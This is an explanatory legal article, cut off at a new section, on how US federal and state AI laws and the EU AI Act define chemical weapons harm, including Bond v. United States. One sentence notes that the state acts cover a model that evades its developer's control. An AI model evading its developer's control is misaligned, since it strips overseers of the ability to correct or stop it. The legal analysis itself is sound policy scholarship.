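# How AI statutes and executive orders define chemical weapons harm

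## The laws and orders that name chemical weapons

In treaty law, a chemical weapon is a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, that someone holds or uses for a prohibited purpose, or a munition or device designed to release it. Since 2023, officials and legislators in the United States and the European Union have included chemical weapons in a new kind of rule for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They worry that a general model, which answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, might give people technical help with a weapon that they could not have made or used alone. The rules nearly always group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, under the abbreviation CBRN. Each instrument covers the group in only a few words, hardly any of which explain what a chemical weapon is.

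Whether such a rule covers chlorine, a bomb or fentanyl therefore depends on short phrases, and on which text is in force. As of December 2026, two of the main instruments bind developers, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Two more, in New York and Illinois, take effect on January 1, 2027. The others are not in force: a rescinded presidential order, a vetoed California bill and a New York text that the state soon repealed. They still matter because later drafters borrowed or deliberately departed from them.

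### Federal orders

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can reach private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, and based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defense. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. To count as dual-use, it also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's leading example was making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear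 (CBRN) weapons easier for non-experts to obtain or use.

Chemical weapons thus entered American AI policy as part of a test for which models the government should watch. A model could meet that test through its capabilities alone, even if nobody had been hurt and no weapon existed. Until the Commerce Department settled technical conditions, the order applied its reporting rules to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the order set no special threshold for chemistry. The rest of the order also emphasizes biology over chemistry. Its section on CBRN threats has "a particular focus on biological weapons", and before official testing guidance existed, companies had to report test results on biological weapons, with no matching item for chemical ones. The order's clearest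 task on chemical threats was for the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether a model's outputs might represent chemical threats or hazards, among several other kinds.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2024 and known as NSM-25, had made the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the federal standards agency NIST, the main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. NSM-25 listed chemical weapons among the risks to test for, along with cybersecurity and biosecurity, and left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The paragraph that lists chemical weapons does not explain the term.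 According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the institute's guidance also had to address how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons. It is hard to decide how to measure chemical weapons capabilities without first deciding which chemicals count. NSM-25 formally remained in force for more than sixteen months after the order was rescinded, until Trump replaced it with another memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

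Three days earlier, Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capability, which the National Security Agency is to judge through a classified benchmarking process. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. It does not mention chemical weapons or CBRN. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety toward AI security, meaning the protection of systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks. "Frontier model" now has two meanings in the United States. The federal order will use the classified cyber threshold while the state acts use computing power, so a model could meet one definition without meeting the other.

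### California

California first tried a broad safety bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. Its central term was "critical harm", and CBRN weapons came first in its list of ways a model could cause such harm.

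A year later the state enacted a narrower law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines the terms that the other states later adopted. The law drops SB 1047's cost test and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

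The heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to large frontier developers. The act uses "catastrophic risk" in place of "critical harm", and help with a CBRN weapon is one way a risk can qualify. A business that only licenses someone else's model or builds a product on one falls outside the developer definitions, so a chemical company using a purchased chatbot is not a frontier developer, whatever it asks the chatbot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this exclusion for New York's matching provisions.

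### New York and Illinois

New York has had two laws under one name. The legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), bill S 6953-B, in June 2025. It resembled California's vetoed bill more than the law California later enacted. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models, and it too used the term "critical harm". It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

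Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on December 19, 2025, but only after agreeing with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces part of her memorandum on the agreement. The promised replacement, S 8828, followed in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps its title, but one clause of S 8828 repeals the whole 2025 article and inserts a new one. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, with an exception for academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

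The 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law. Counting from the December signature, that was March 19, 2026, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement, so the old definition of critical harm may have been in force for about a week. The bigger problem for readers is that commentary published between the two signings can mix the versions. For instance, the Davis Wright Tremaine alert of December 2025 gives the casualty threshold of the 2025 text alongside the lower fines of the negotiated one.

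The Illinois General Assembly followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large frontier developers must publish their risk frameworks and hire independent auditors from January 1, 2028. The act's thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's.

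All three state acts could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California acts possible prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; that would take Congress or a court.

### The European Union

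The EU AI Act is a regulation, a form of EU law that applies in every member state without national legislation. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Those for providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly what American drafters call foundation models, have applied since August 2, 2025. They bind any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, so the EU rules can cover models that no American state act does.

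Chemical weapons appear in recital 110, not in the articles that set out these duties. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but impose no obligations themselves. This one mentions CBRN risks among those that international approaches have identified. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can rely on it to show compliance, and others must do so some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies to providers of systemic-risk models, makes CBRN one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

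The Act gave the Commission enforcement powers over these providers, including fines, from August 2, 2026, a year after their duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring. The proposal did not change the definition of systemic risk or postpone the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

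### The operative words

The table sets out what each instrument provides on chemical weapons. Words in quotation marks are the instruments' own; the EU entries are paraphrases.

| Instrument | Weapon | Act | Model's contribution | Scale | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear (CBRN) weapons" | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety; no number | None; a model with safeguards still counts |
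| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" | "creation or use" | "caused or materially enabled" | "mass casualties" | Information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" elsewhere; other software to which the model "did not materially contribute"; harm not due to the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | Same as SB 1047 | "creation or use" | "caused or materially enabled" | "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damages | No exclusion for public information; harm by "an intervening human actor", unless three conditions hold |
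| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Same as SB 1047 | "creation or release" | "expert-level assistance"; the developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property loss, from "a single incident" | Information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere; "lawful activity of the federal government"; other software, if the model did not materially contribute |
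| EU AI Act, recital 110 | CBRN risks, including weapons | Development, design, acquisition or use | Lowering barriers to entry | Systemic risk: significant effect on the EU market, able to spread at scale; no number | None specific to chemical weapons |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN attacks or accidents, and related weapons or materials | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution or use | Significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the possible impact | As in the Act; no number | None specific to chemical weapons |

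The texts fall into two groups. The federal order and the EU instruments focus on whether a model makes weapons easier to get, and they explicitly name the earlier stages of design and acquisition. The state texts are based on a harm, or the risk of one, and include a number or at least a phrase about mass casualties. A model that taught a novice how to obtain a nerve agent, with no prospect of a mass-casualty event, might have met the order's test but would probably not meet California's.

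The EU Code also differs from the American texts on CBRN by covering "accidents" as well as attacks, and "materials" as well as weapons. Both terms are relevant to substances with ordinary industrial uses.

### Where the wording came from

The figure of 10^26 began as the order's provisional reporting trigger. SB 1047 adopted the figure, along with much of the order's technical description of a large computing cluster, including the networking speed of 100 gigabits per second. Every later state text has kept the 10^26 figure. But California's drafters dropped the order's chemical wording, including "non-experts", "acquire" and "barrier of entry", when they switched from describing dangerous models to describing harm.

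New York's 2025 text clearly resembles SB 1047. Both use the term "critical harm", the pairing "creation or use" and the causal phrase "caused or materially enabled", though New York's specifies a number of casualties and omits the exclusion for public information. By the time the bill reached Governor Hochul, California had enacted SB 53 with different language, and her side of the bargain was to bring New York into line with it. Hochul complained that the 2025 text would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. On chemical weapons, the replacement is more specific about the help a model must give for the definition to apply, but not about the weapon itself.

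Illinois then took the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" across the three states. The CBRN clause matches word for word in the enacted texts, so any mistake or ambiguity in it appears in all three laws. The firm argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. A California court's reading of the clause would not bind judges in New York or Illinois, but if the firm is right, they would have an obvious reason to look at it.

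SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, ended its list of critical harms with a residual category, "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A lawyer who doubted whether a toxic release involved a chemical weapon could have argued that it was a grave harm under that clause. The bill's successors, SB 53 and the acts modeled on it, have no equivalent. They do cover a model that commits certain crimes, such as murder or assault, with no meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control. But when a person causes a poisoning with a model's advice, only the CBRN clause can apply, so coverage depends much more on the meaning of "chemical weapon" than it did under SB 1047.

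### A term without a definition

None of the state texts defines "chemical weapon". SB 1047 has fifteen entries in its definitions section, SB 53 has twelve, the amended RAISE Act has sixteen, and the Illinois act has a comparable set. They define terms such as "affiliate", "deploy" and "model weight", and the three enacted laws also define "property". Section 3 of Executive Order 14110 has thirty-three lettered paragraphs. It defines "synthetic biology", "omics" and a standard for mobile-phone networks, but it only spells out the abbreviation CBRN. The glossary of the EU Code does not define a chemical weapon either.

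The legislative findings, which courts sometimes consult when a term is unclear, do little to clarify what counts as chemical weapons harm. The findings in SB 1047 refer to "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", which suggests harm on a large scale. The findings in SB 53 mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but do not mention chemical weapons, although the operative clause does.

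The drafters could easily have borrowed a definition of a chemical weapon by cross-reference, since international treaty law and federal criminal law both contain long ones. They borrowed other definitions this way. The order took its meaning of "critical infrastructure" from the USA PATRIOT Act, and SB 315 takes its meaning of "artificial intelligence" from another Illinois statute. The legislatures may have meant to leave the chemical weapons definitions out, but it seems at least as likely that the drafters were thinking about AI, treated CBRN as a familiar label and did not notice that "chemical" needed defining.

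Officials could still fill part of the gap. The amended RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law, which arguably includes defining terms the law leaves undefined. California's provision is narrower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend updates, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

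## What "chemical weapon" means when an AI law does not say

A court interpreting an undefined term in a statute usually starts with the term's ordinary meaning, then looks at how other laws use it. For "chemical weapon", these two steps can give different answers. In everyday speech the phrase suggests something like mustard gas or sarin, but the main legal definition, which comes from a treaty, covers almost any poison that someone means to use on people. No court or regulator has yet settled which meaning applies in an AI law, so any reading of the state acts is open to dispute for now. Most of the material for arguing about it comes from the treaty, American criminal law and a Supreme Court case about a poisoned doorknob.

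### The treaty definition

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and 190 countries had joined it by 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspection body in The Hague, publishes the convention's definitions. Article II defines chemical weapons as any of the following, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors; munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals; and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions and devices. So an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon, as is a drum of nerve agent without a shell.

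A toxic chemical is one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, permanently harm them or temporarily incapacitate them. The definition sets no minimum potency or dose, and it applies regardless of the chemical's origin or how it was produced. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method, so the term covers many ordinary industrial materials.

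On their own, those definitions would turn much of a chemical plant's stock into weapons. An exception prevents this. Toxic chemicals and precursors are not weapons if their holder intends them for "purposes not prohibited" by the Convention, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Article II lists the permitted purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
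- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

This is the general purpose criterion. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Convention expressly defines only the permitted purposes, and a toxic chemical held for any other purpose is a weapon. A drum of pesticide in a farm supplier's warehouse is therefore an ordinary product, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone buys it to poison a crowd, even if the drum is still sealed. The condition about types and quantities guards against false excuses. For example, a laboratory that stores tons of a nerve agent may claim to do research, but that quantity does not fit a research purpose.

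### What the schedules do

The Convention's three schedules identify chemicals for verification, meaning that governments must declare certain activities with them and accept inspections. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history as weapons or a high potential for that use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, while Schedule 3 can include chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities. People looking for a list of chemical weapons often mistake the schedules for the definition, but the definitions of "toxic chemical" and "precursor" mention them only in a closing parenthesis, as lists of chemicals identified for verification.

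A chemical can be a chemical weapon before it is listed in Schedule 1. According to OPCW (2019), one criterion for adding a chemical to that schedule is that somebody has already developed, produced, stockpiled or used it "as a chemical weapon as defined in Article II". The OPCW also states explicitly, in explaining the general purpose criterion, that any chemical intended for weapons purposes counts, including one such as chlorine that is on none of the schedules.

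A purpose test has an advantage over a list because it covers new poisons that have not been listed yet. It is also less certain, because an inspector can check a substance against a list but usually has to infer intent from how much of the substance someone has and what they have been doing with it.

### The federal crime

The Convention binds governments, and in the United States it does not create crimes by itself. Congress created the crimes in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Section 229, the first section of the U.S. Code's chapter on chemical weapons (Chapter 11B), makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. It is also a crime to help someone else do so "in any way".

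The definition in *18 U.S.C. § 229F (Definitions)* follows Article II almost word for word, including the phrase "together or separately" and the exception for permitted purposes when the types and quantities fit those purposes. But Congress defined peaceful purposes as those related to an industrial, agricultural, research, medical or pharmaceutical activity "or other activity", and limited the exception for military purposes unrelated to chemical weapons to those of the United States. The chapter also has a separate section on individual self-defense devices.

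A treaty definition that governments wrote for armies and factories thus became an element of a crime that any individual could commit. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania soon used it in a case that arose from a marital quarrel.

### Bond v. United States

According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States*, Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist from Lansdale, Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, from Amazon. Both can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to give Haynes an uncomfortable rash.

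Between November 2006 and June 2007, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but once, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. She called the local police repeatedly, but they took no action. Postal inspectors eventually put up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with violating section 229.

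On the chemical weapons charges, the government argued that Bond's chemicals were toxic chemicals because they could cause death, and that her purpose was not peaceful because she meant to hurt someone. A toxic chemical without a permitted purpose is a chemical weapon, so the government concluded that she had knowingly used one. Bond answered that "peaceful" should mean the opposite of "warlike", and that her conduct, however bad, was not warlike. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected that argument and her claim that the statute exceeded Congress's powers under the Constitution.

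On June 2, 2014, all nine justices voted to reverse, though for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them. He avoided the constitutional question, as the Court usually does when it can decide a case on other grounds. He also declined to interpret the Convention, although he doubted that the countries that ratified it had any interest in an assault like Bond's. He based the decision on section 229 and the general presumption that a federal statute does not take over the states' traditional job of punishing local crime unless Congress clearly indicates that it means to.

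Courts normally apply a presumption of that kind only where a text is ambiguous, and the definition in section 229F seems plain enough. Roberts found it ambiguous because it was improbably broad for something called a "chemical weapon". Reading it literally would also have had "deeply serious" consequences, and there was no apparent reason to go so far under a treaty about warfare and terrorism. In "this curious case", the Court could therefore insist on a clear indication that Congress meant to cover purely local crimes, and it found none.

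Roberts then turned to ordinary language, in the part of the opinion that matters most for the AI acts. He wrote that "an educated user of English" would not apply the term to what Bond did. In everyday speech, hurting someone with a chemical is not the same as attacking them with a chemical weapon. The natural meaning depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances of their use, and an ordinary person would not associate Bond's chemicals, or how she used them, with chemical warfare. Dictionaries also connect "weapon" with combat, and nobody would describe putting irritants on a mailbox as combat.

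According to the opinion, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the literal reading would have turned a statute about war, assassination and terrorism into "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". Pennsylvania could prosecute Bond under its own laws. Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) reports that the Court concluded that preventing chemical warfare does not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard".

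Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed with the majority only that Bond should win. They thought the statute plainly covered what she did and was unconstitutional for that reason. Scalia accused the majority of finding ambiguity in a clear text because its effect was unwelcome. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes his summary of the new rule: whatever has improbably broad, deeply serious and apparently unnecessary consequences "is ambiguous!" Denniston (2014), in *Opinion analysis*, reports that Scalia also complained that the majority's "gruesome surgery" had left a law that probably could not support any prosecution. According to a case brief by LexPlug, Thomas also argued that the treaty power does not extend to purely domestic affairs with no link to foreign relations, and Alito that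 it covers only matters of legitimate international concern.

Scalia had the stronger argument about the text. According to a commentary from Marquette University Law School, Congress had arguably supplied the clear statement the Court demanded by writing so broad a definition. But the majority's reading is the law, and it left section 229F in place. Since 2014, the federal definition has been the treaty's definition with an exception for purely local crime, and the Court did not define the limits of that exception.

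### State criminal law

New York has its own crimes of possessing and using chemical weapons, in article 490 of its Penal Law, on terrorism. *§ 490.05 Definitions* takes most of its wording from the Convention but leaves out the purpose exception, so "a toxic chemical or its precursors" is a chemical weapon without qualification. Read alone, the definition makes the chlorine at a waterworks a chemical weapon. It also covers devices that release dangerous radiation.

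The exceptions to the criminal offenses are in a separate section of the New York Penal Law, *§ 490.70 Limitations*. One covers possession or use of "a chemical weapon solely for a purpose not prohibited". That phrase would be a contradiction under the Convention, where a chemical held for a permitted purpose is not a weapon. Another exception covers household products in the quantity and concentration sold in shops, whatever the defendant meant to do with them. The Convention has no such exception for someone who poisons people with drain cleaner, so New York's law is narrower on this point. New York's "toxic chemical" must also be able to cause death, serious physical injury or permanent harm, whereas temporary incapacitation is enough under the Convention.

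New York law applies the term "chemical weapon" to small attacks as well as mass ones. Under New York Penal Law Section 490.40, a person commits second-degree criminal possession by holding a chemical weapon with intent to kill or seriously injure more than two people. One intended victim is enough if the person also aims to intimidate civilians or influence the government.

Illinois takes another approach. In the terrorism article of the Illinois Compiled Statutes, *Sec. 29D-10. Definitions* defines "livestock", "crops" and "animal feed" but not a chemical weapon. The offenses describe the harm or the substance instead. *Sec. 29D-15.1. Causing a catastrophe* makes it a crime to knowingly cause a catastrophe by means that include the "release of poison", and serious injury to five people is enough to count as a catastrophe. *§ 29D-15.2. Possession of a deadly substance* covers possessing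 any "poisonous gas" or deadly chemical "contaminant or agent" in order to commit a felony.

The AI acts do not refer to any of this. New York's amended RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention the Penal Law. The Penal Law's definitions in article 490 apply only "as used in this article". Illinois's SB 315 does not cite the state's Criminal Code, and California's SB 53 does not cite section 11417 of the state's Penal Code, which has its own wording on chemical warfare agents.

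### Two readings of the state acts

In all three acts, the clause covers expert-level help from a frontier model with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. A lawyer who wants it to cover as much as possible would take what can be called the purpose reading:

1. "Chemical weapon" already has a settled legal meaning, in the Convention and in federal criminal law.
2. A legislature that uses a term with a settled legal meaning, and does not define it, presumably intends that meaning.
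3. Under that meaning, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit.
4. Poisoning people is not a permitted purpose.
5. So the clause covers help with any toxic chemical that someone means to use to harm people.

The opposing argument, the ordinary-meaning reading, runs like this:

1. Words that a statute leaves undefined take their ordinary meaning.
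2. In ordinary English, as the Supreme Court found in Bond, a chemical weapon is an instrument of something like combat, and both the chemical and the circumstances matter.
3. Most poisons, and most poisonings, do not fit that description.
4. So the clause covers help with agents and devices made for warfare or mass attack, and leaves other poisonings to other laws.

The two readings give the same result in many cases. Both cover help with releasing sarin in a subway, provided the other conditions hold. Both exclude Bond's poisoning of a doorknob, because it could never have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Both also exclude an accident at a chemical plant, because nobody meant to hurt anyone and nobody would call the plant a weapon. The readings differ when someone deliberately poisons many people with a substance that has an ordinary use and no history of military use.

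The Convention's definition can also be narrower than the ordinary meaning. A defense laboratory that makes a little sarin to test gas masks has no chemical weapon under the Convention, because its purpose is permitted, but most people would say that it has one.

#### Ordinary meaning

The ordinary-meaning reading is easier to defend under the AI acts than it was in 2014, when Bond had to persuade the Court to look past an express definition of "chemical weapon." The AI acts don't define the term, so a judge can start with what an educated user of English would call a chemical weapon.

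It is less clear how an ordinary English speaker would describe a mass poisoning. Roberts's opinion treats the circumstances as part of the meaning, and they can make a common chemical a weapon as easily as they can keep it from being one. The opinion also describes the Convention as an effort to extend the ban beyond states at war, and it mentions the sarin attacks by Japanese extremists in 1994 and 1995. That history is hard to square with a dictionary sense of "weapon" that requires combat. Few English speakers would hesitate to call a deliberate gas attack on a crowded station a chemical weapons attack, even if the gas came from a factory. The slow contamination of a food supply is a harder case, because someone might well call it a mass poisoning without thinking of the word "weapon".

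#### Related statutes

Courts often read statutes on the same subject together, on the theory that a legislature uses its terms consistently. This supports the purpose reading most in New York, where the legislature has applied the exact phrase "chemical weapon" to toxic chemicals in general. But a judge who adopted that definition would have to decide whether to adopt its exceptions too, which are in a separate section and limit only certain criminal offenses. Leaving them out would make every toxic chemical a weapon, which nobody can have intended, while including them would give the AI act an exception for household products that its drafters never discussed.

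In Illinois the same method favors the ordinary-meaning reading. The state's legislators used "release of poison" and "poisonous gas" when they wanted to cover all poisonings, but in SB 315 they wrote "chemical weapon". They took that phrase from California and New York, however, so it is poor evidence of what they in particular had in mind.

That common wording is also a reason not to rely on state criminal law to define the term. If each state's courts used their own criminal code, the same clause would have three meanings, and a developer would have to assess a single model against all of them. The Convention and the federal statute can supply a single meaning, as can ordinary English, though more loosely. Someone who favors the narrow view can reply that the drafters borrowed definitions elsewhere in these acts but did not do so here.

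#### Neighboring words

Another familiar rule is that a word in a list takes some of its meaning from the words beside it. In this clause, "chemical" appears beside "biological, radiological, or nuclear". Nuclear weapons in particular are associated with destruction on a military scale, and a jar of rat poison does not seem to belong in the same list. The whole phrase has also been used as a label for weapons of mass destruction, a term that has its own definitions in federal law and matters more for explosives.

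The rule gives only limited support for reading "chemical weapon" as a weapon capable of mass casualties, because the neighboring term "biological" can be just as broad. New York's Penal Law, for example, defines a biological weapon as any biological agent, toxin, vector or delivery system. The acts also already address scale through their thresholds for casualties and property damage. If "chemical weapon" itself meant something capable of mass casualties, the casualty threshold would add much less, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives each part of a sentence some effect.

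For the same reason, the main worry in Bond hardly arises. Roberts feared that a literal reading would make the simplest assaults federal crimes. The casualty threshold in the AI acts excludes those assaults, whatever "chemical weapon" means. The presumption that decided Bond does not apply either, because it protects the states from Congress, and a state legislature that regulates poisonings within its own borders does not intrude on another government's authority. State courts may still find the opinion's remarks about the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" persuasive, but most of the reasons that supported those remarks in Bond would be absent.

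#### Narrow reading of penalties

Courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, since people should be able to know in advance what the state will punish. A developer might ask for similar treatment under the AI acts, but its argument would be weaker than Bond's. The penalties in the New York State Senate's amended act are civil, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue to impose them. They also apply to conduct that does not directly involve a weapon, such as failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or departing from the developer's own frontier AI framework.

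A million-dollar penalty still raises a question of fairness, even in a civil case. The New York act partly addresses this, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that openly adopted either reading and gave its reasons would have a good claim to that exemption. The exemption does not cover failure to report an incident, where a wrong guess about the meaning of "weapon" could have more serious consequences.

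The purpose reading looks stronger for deliberate attacks that meet the casualty threshold, at least in New York. It gives the clause one meaning across the states, and the threshold removes the absurd results that led the Supreme Court to avoid it. But the argument depends heavily on legislators having had the legal term in mind when they wrote "chemical weapon", and the acts contain little evidence of that. A judge who thought the legislators meant the phrase in its ordinary sense could reject the purpose reading without making a legal error.

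### How EU courts would approach it

Under the EU AI Act, the ordinary meaning of a term is only part of the analysis. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on EU law, considers a provision's wording together with its context and the aims of the legislation. A practical reason is that EU legislation exists in 24 official languages and each version is equally authentic, so a judge cannot settle a case with an English dictionary when the Polish or Greek text may have a slightly different meaning. The Court also generally gives terms in EU legislation a single meaning across the Union, unless the text refers to national law. A German or French criminal definition of a chemical weapon would therefore not control the result.

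Context and purpose both favor a broad reading. All 27 member states belong to the Convention, so its definition is the obvious common reference point, even though the AI Act does not cite it. One of the AI Act's stated aims is a high level of protection for health and safety, and a court would have trouble explaining how excluding a mass poisoning because the poison had a commercial use served that aim. American judges also consider purpose, and Roberts relied on the Convention's purpose to narrow a statute, but the Court in Luxembourg gives purpose more weight and routinely considers it when reading any provision.

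The definition matters less in Europe, however. Recital 110 gives chemical risks as an example and does not require the Commission to prove that a "chemical weapon" was involved. The legal duties depend on systemic risk, which a model could pose through a poisoning whether or not anyone called the poison a weapon. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must assess a risk category that also covers related materials and accidents. Arguing that a substance is not really a weapon might decide a case in Illinois, but in Europe it would leave most of the developer's obligations unchanged.

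## What kind of help from a model counts

Even when a substance is clearly a chemical weapon, an AI law applies only if a model has helped, or might help, someone with it in the way the text describes. Textbooks and search engines also help people who want to make poisons, so the drafters had to separate the help that worried them from help that was already available. The federal order and the EU Code compare what people can do with a model to what they could do without one. Under SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text, the test is the model's part in causing a harm. SB 53 and its copies also require the help to be "expert-level".

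### Lower barriers and greater impact

Executive Order 14110 describes the model's contribution as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", but does not specify the baseline for that comparison. A non-expert might start with nothing, or with an internet connection and a good library, and a model adds much less in the second case. The second baseline seems more natural, since a model cannot lower a barrier that a search engine has already removed. Under that baseline, "substantially" excludes a model that only saves someone an afternoon of searching.

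Whether other AI models belong in the baseline is less clear. If they do, the first model to give serious help with a nerve agent would meet the test, but a rival released a month later with the same abilities would not, because the first had already lowered the barrier. That would be a strange result for a rule meant to help the government identify which models to watch.

The order's CBRN clause is also limited to help for non-experts, so it would not cover a model that could assist only trained chemists. Such a model might still have counted as dual-use, because the words "such as by" make the clause only an example.

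The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives two examples of help that counts. A model can significantly lower the barriers for "malicious actors", who may or may not be experts, or significantly increase the impact they could achieve. A group that can already make a chemical agent gains little from lower barriers, but a model that helped it reach many more victims would fit the second example. Because these are only examples, an accident with no malicious actor can count too.

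The Code is also more definite about the baseline. Signatories agree to gather model-independent information through methods such as web searches, literature reviews and studies of what other models on the market can do. A provider can compare its model with one that has already passed a full assessment. If the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and raises no materially different risk, the provider can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" and skip independent outside evaluation. Public sources and rival models therefore affect how much risk a signatory attributes to its own model, but they do not exclude any kind of help from the assessment.

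### Enabling a harm and contributing to one

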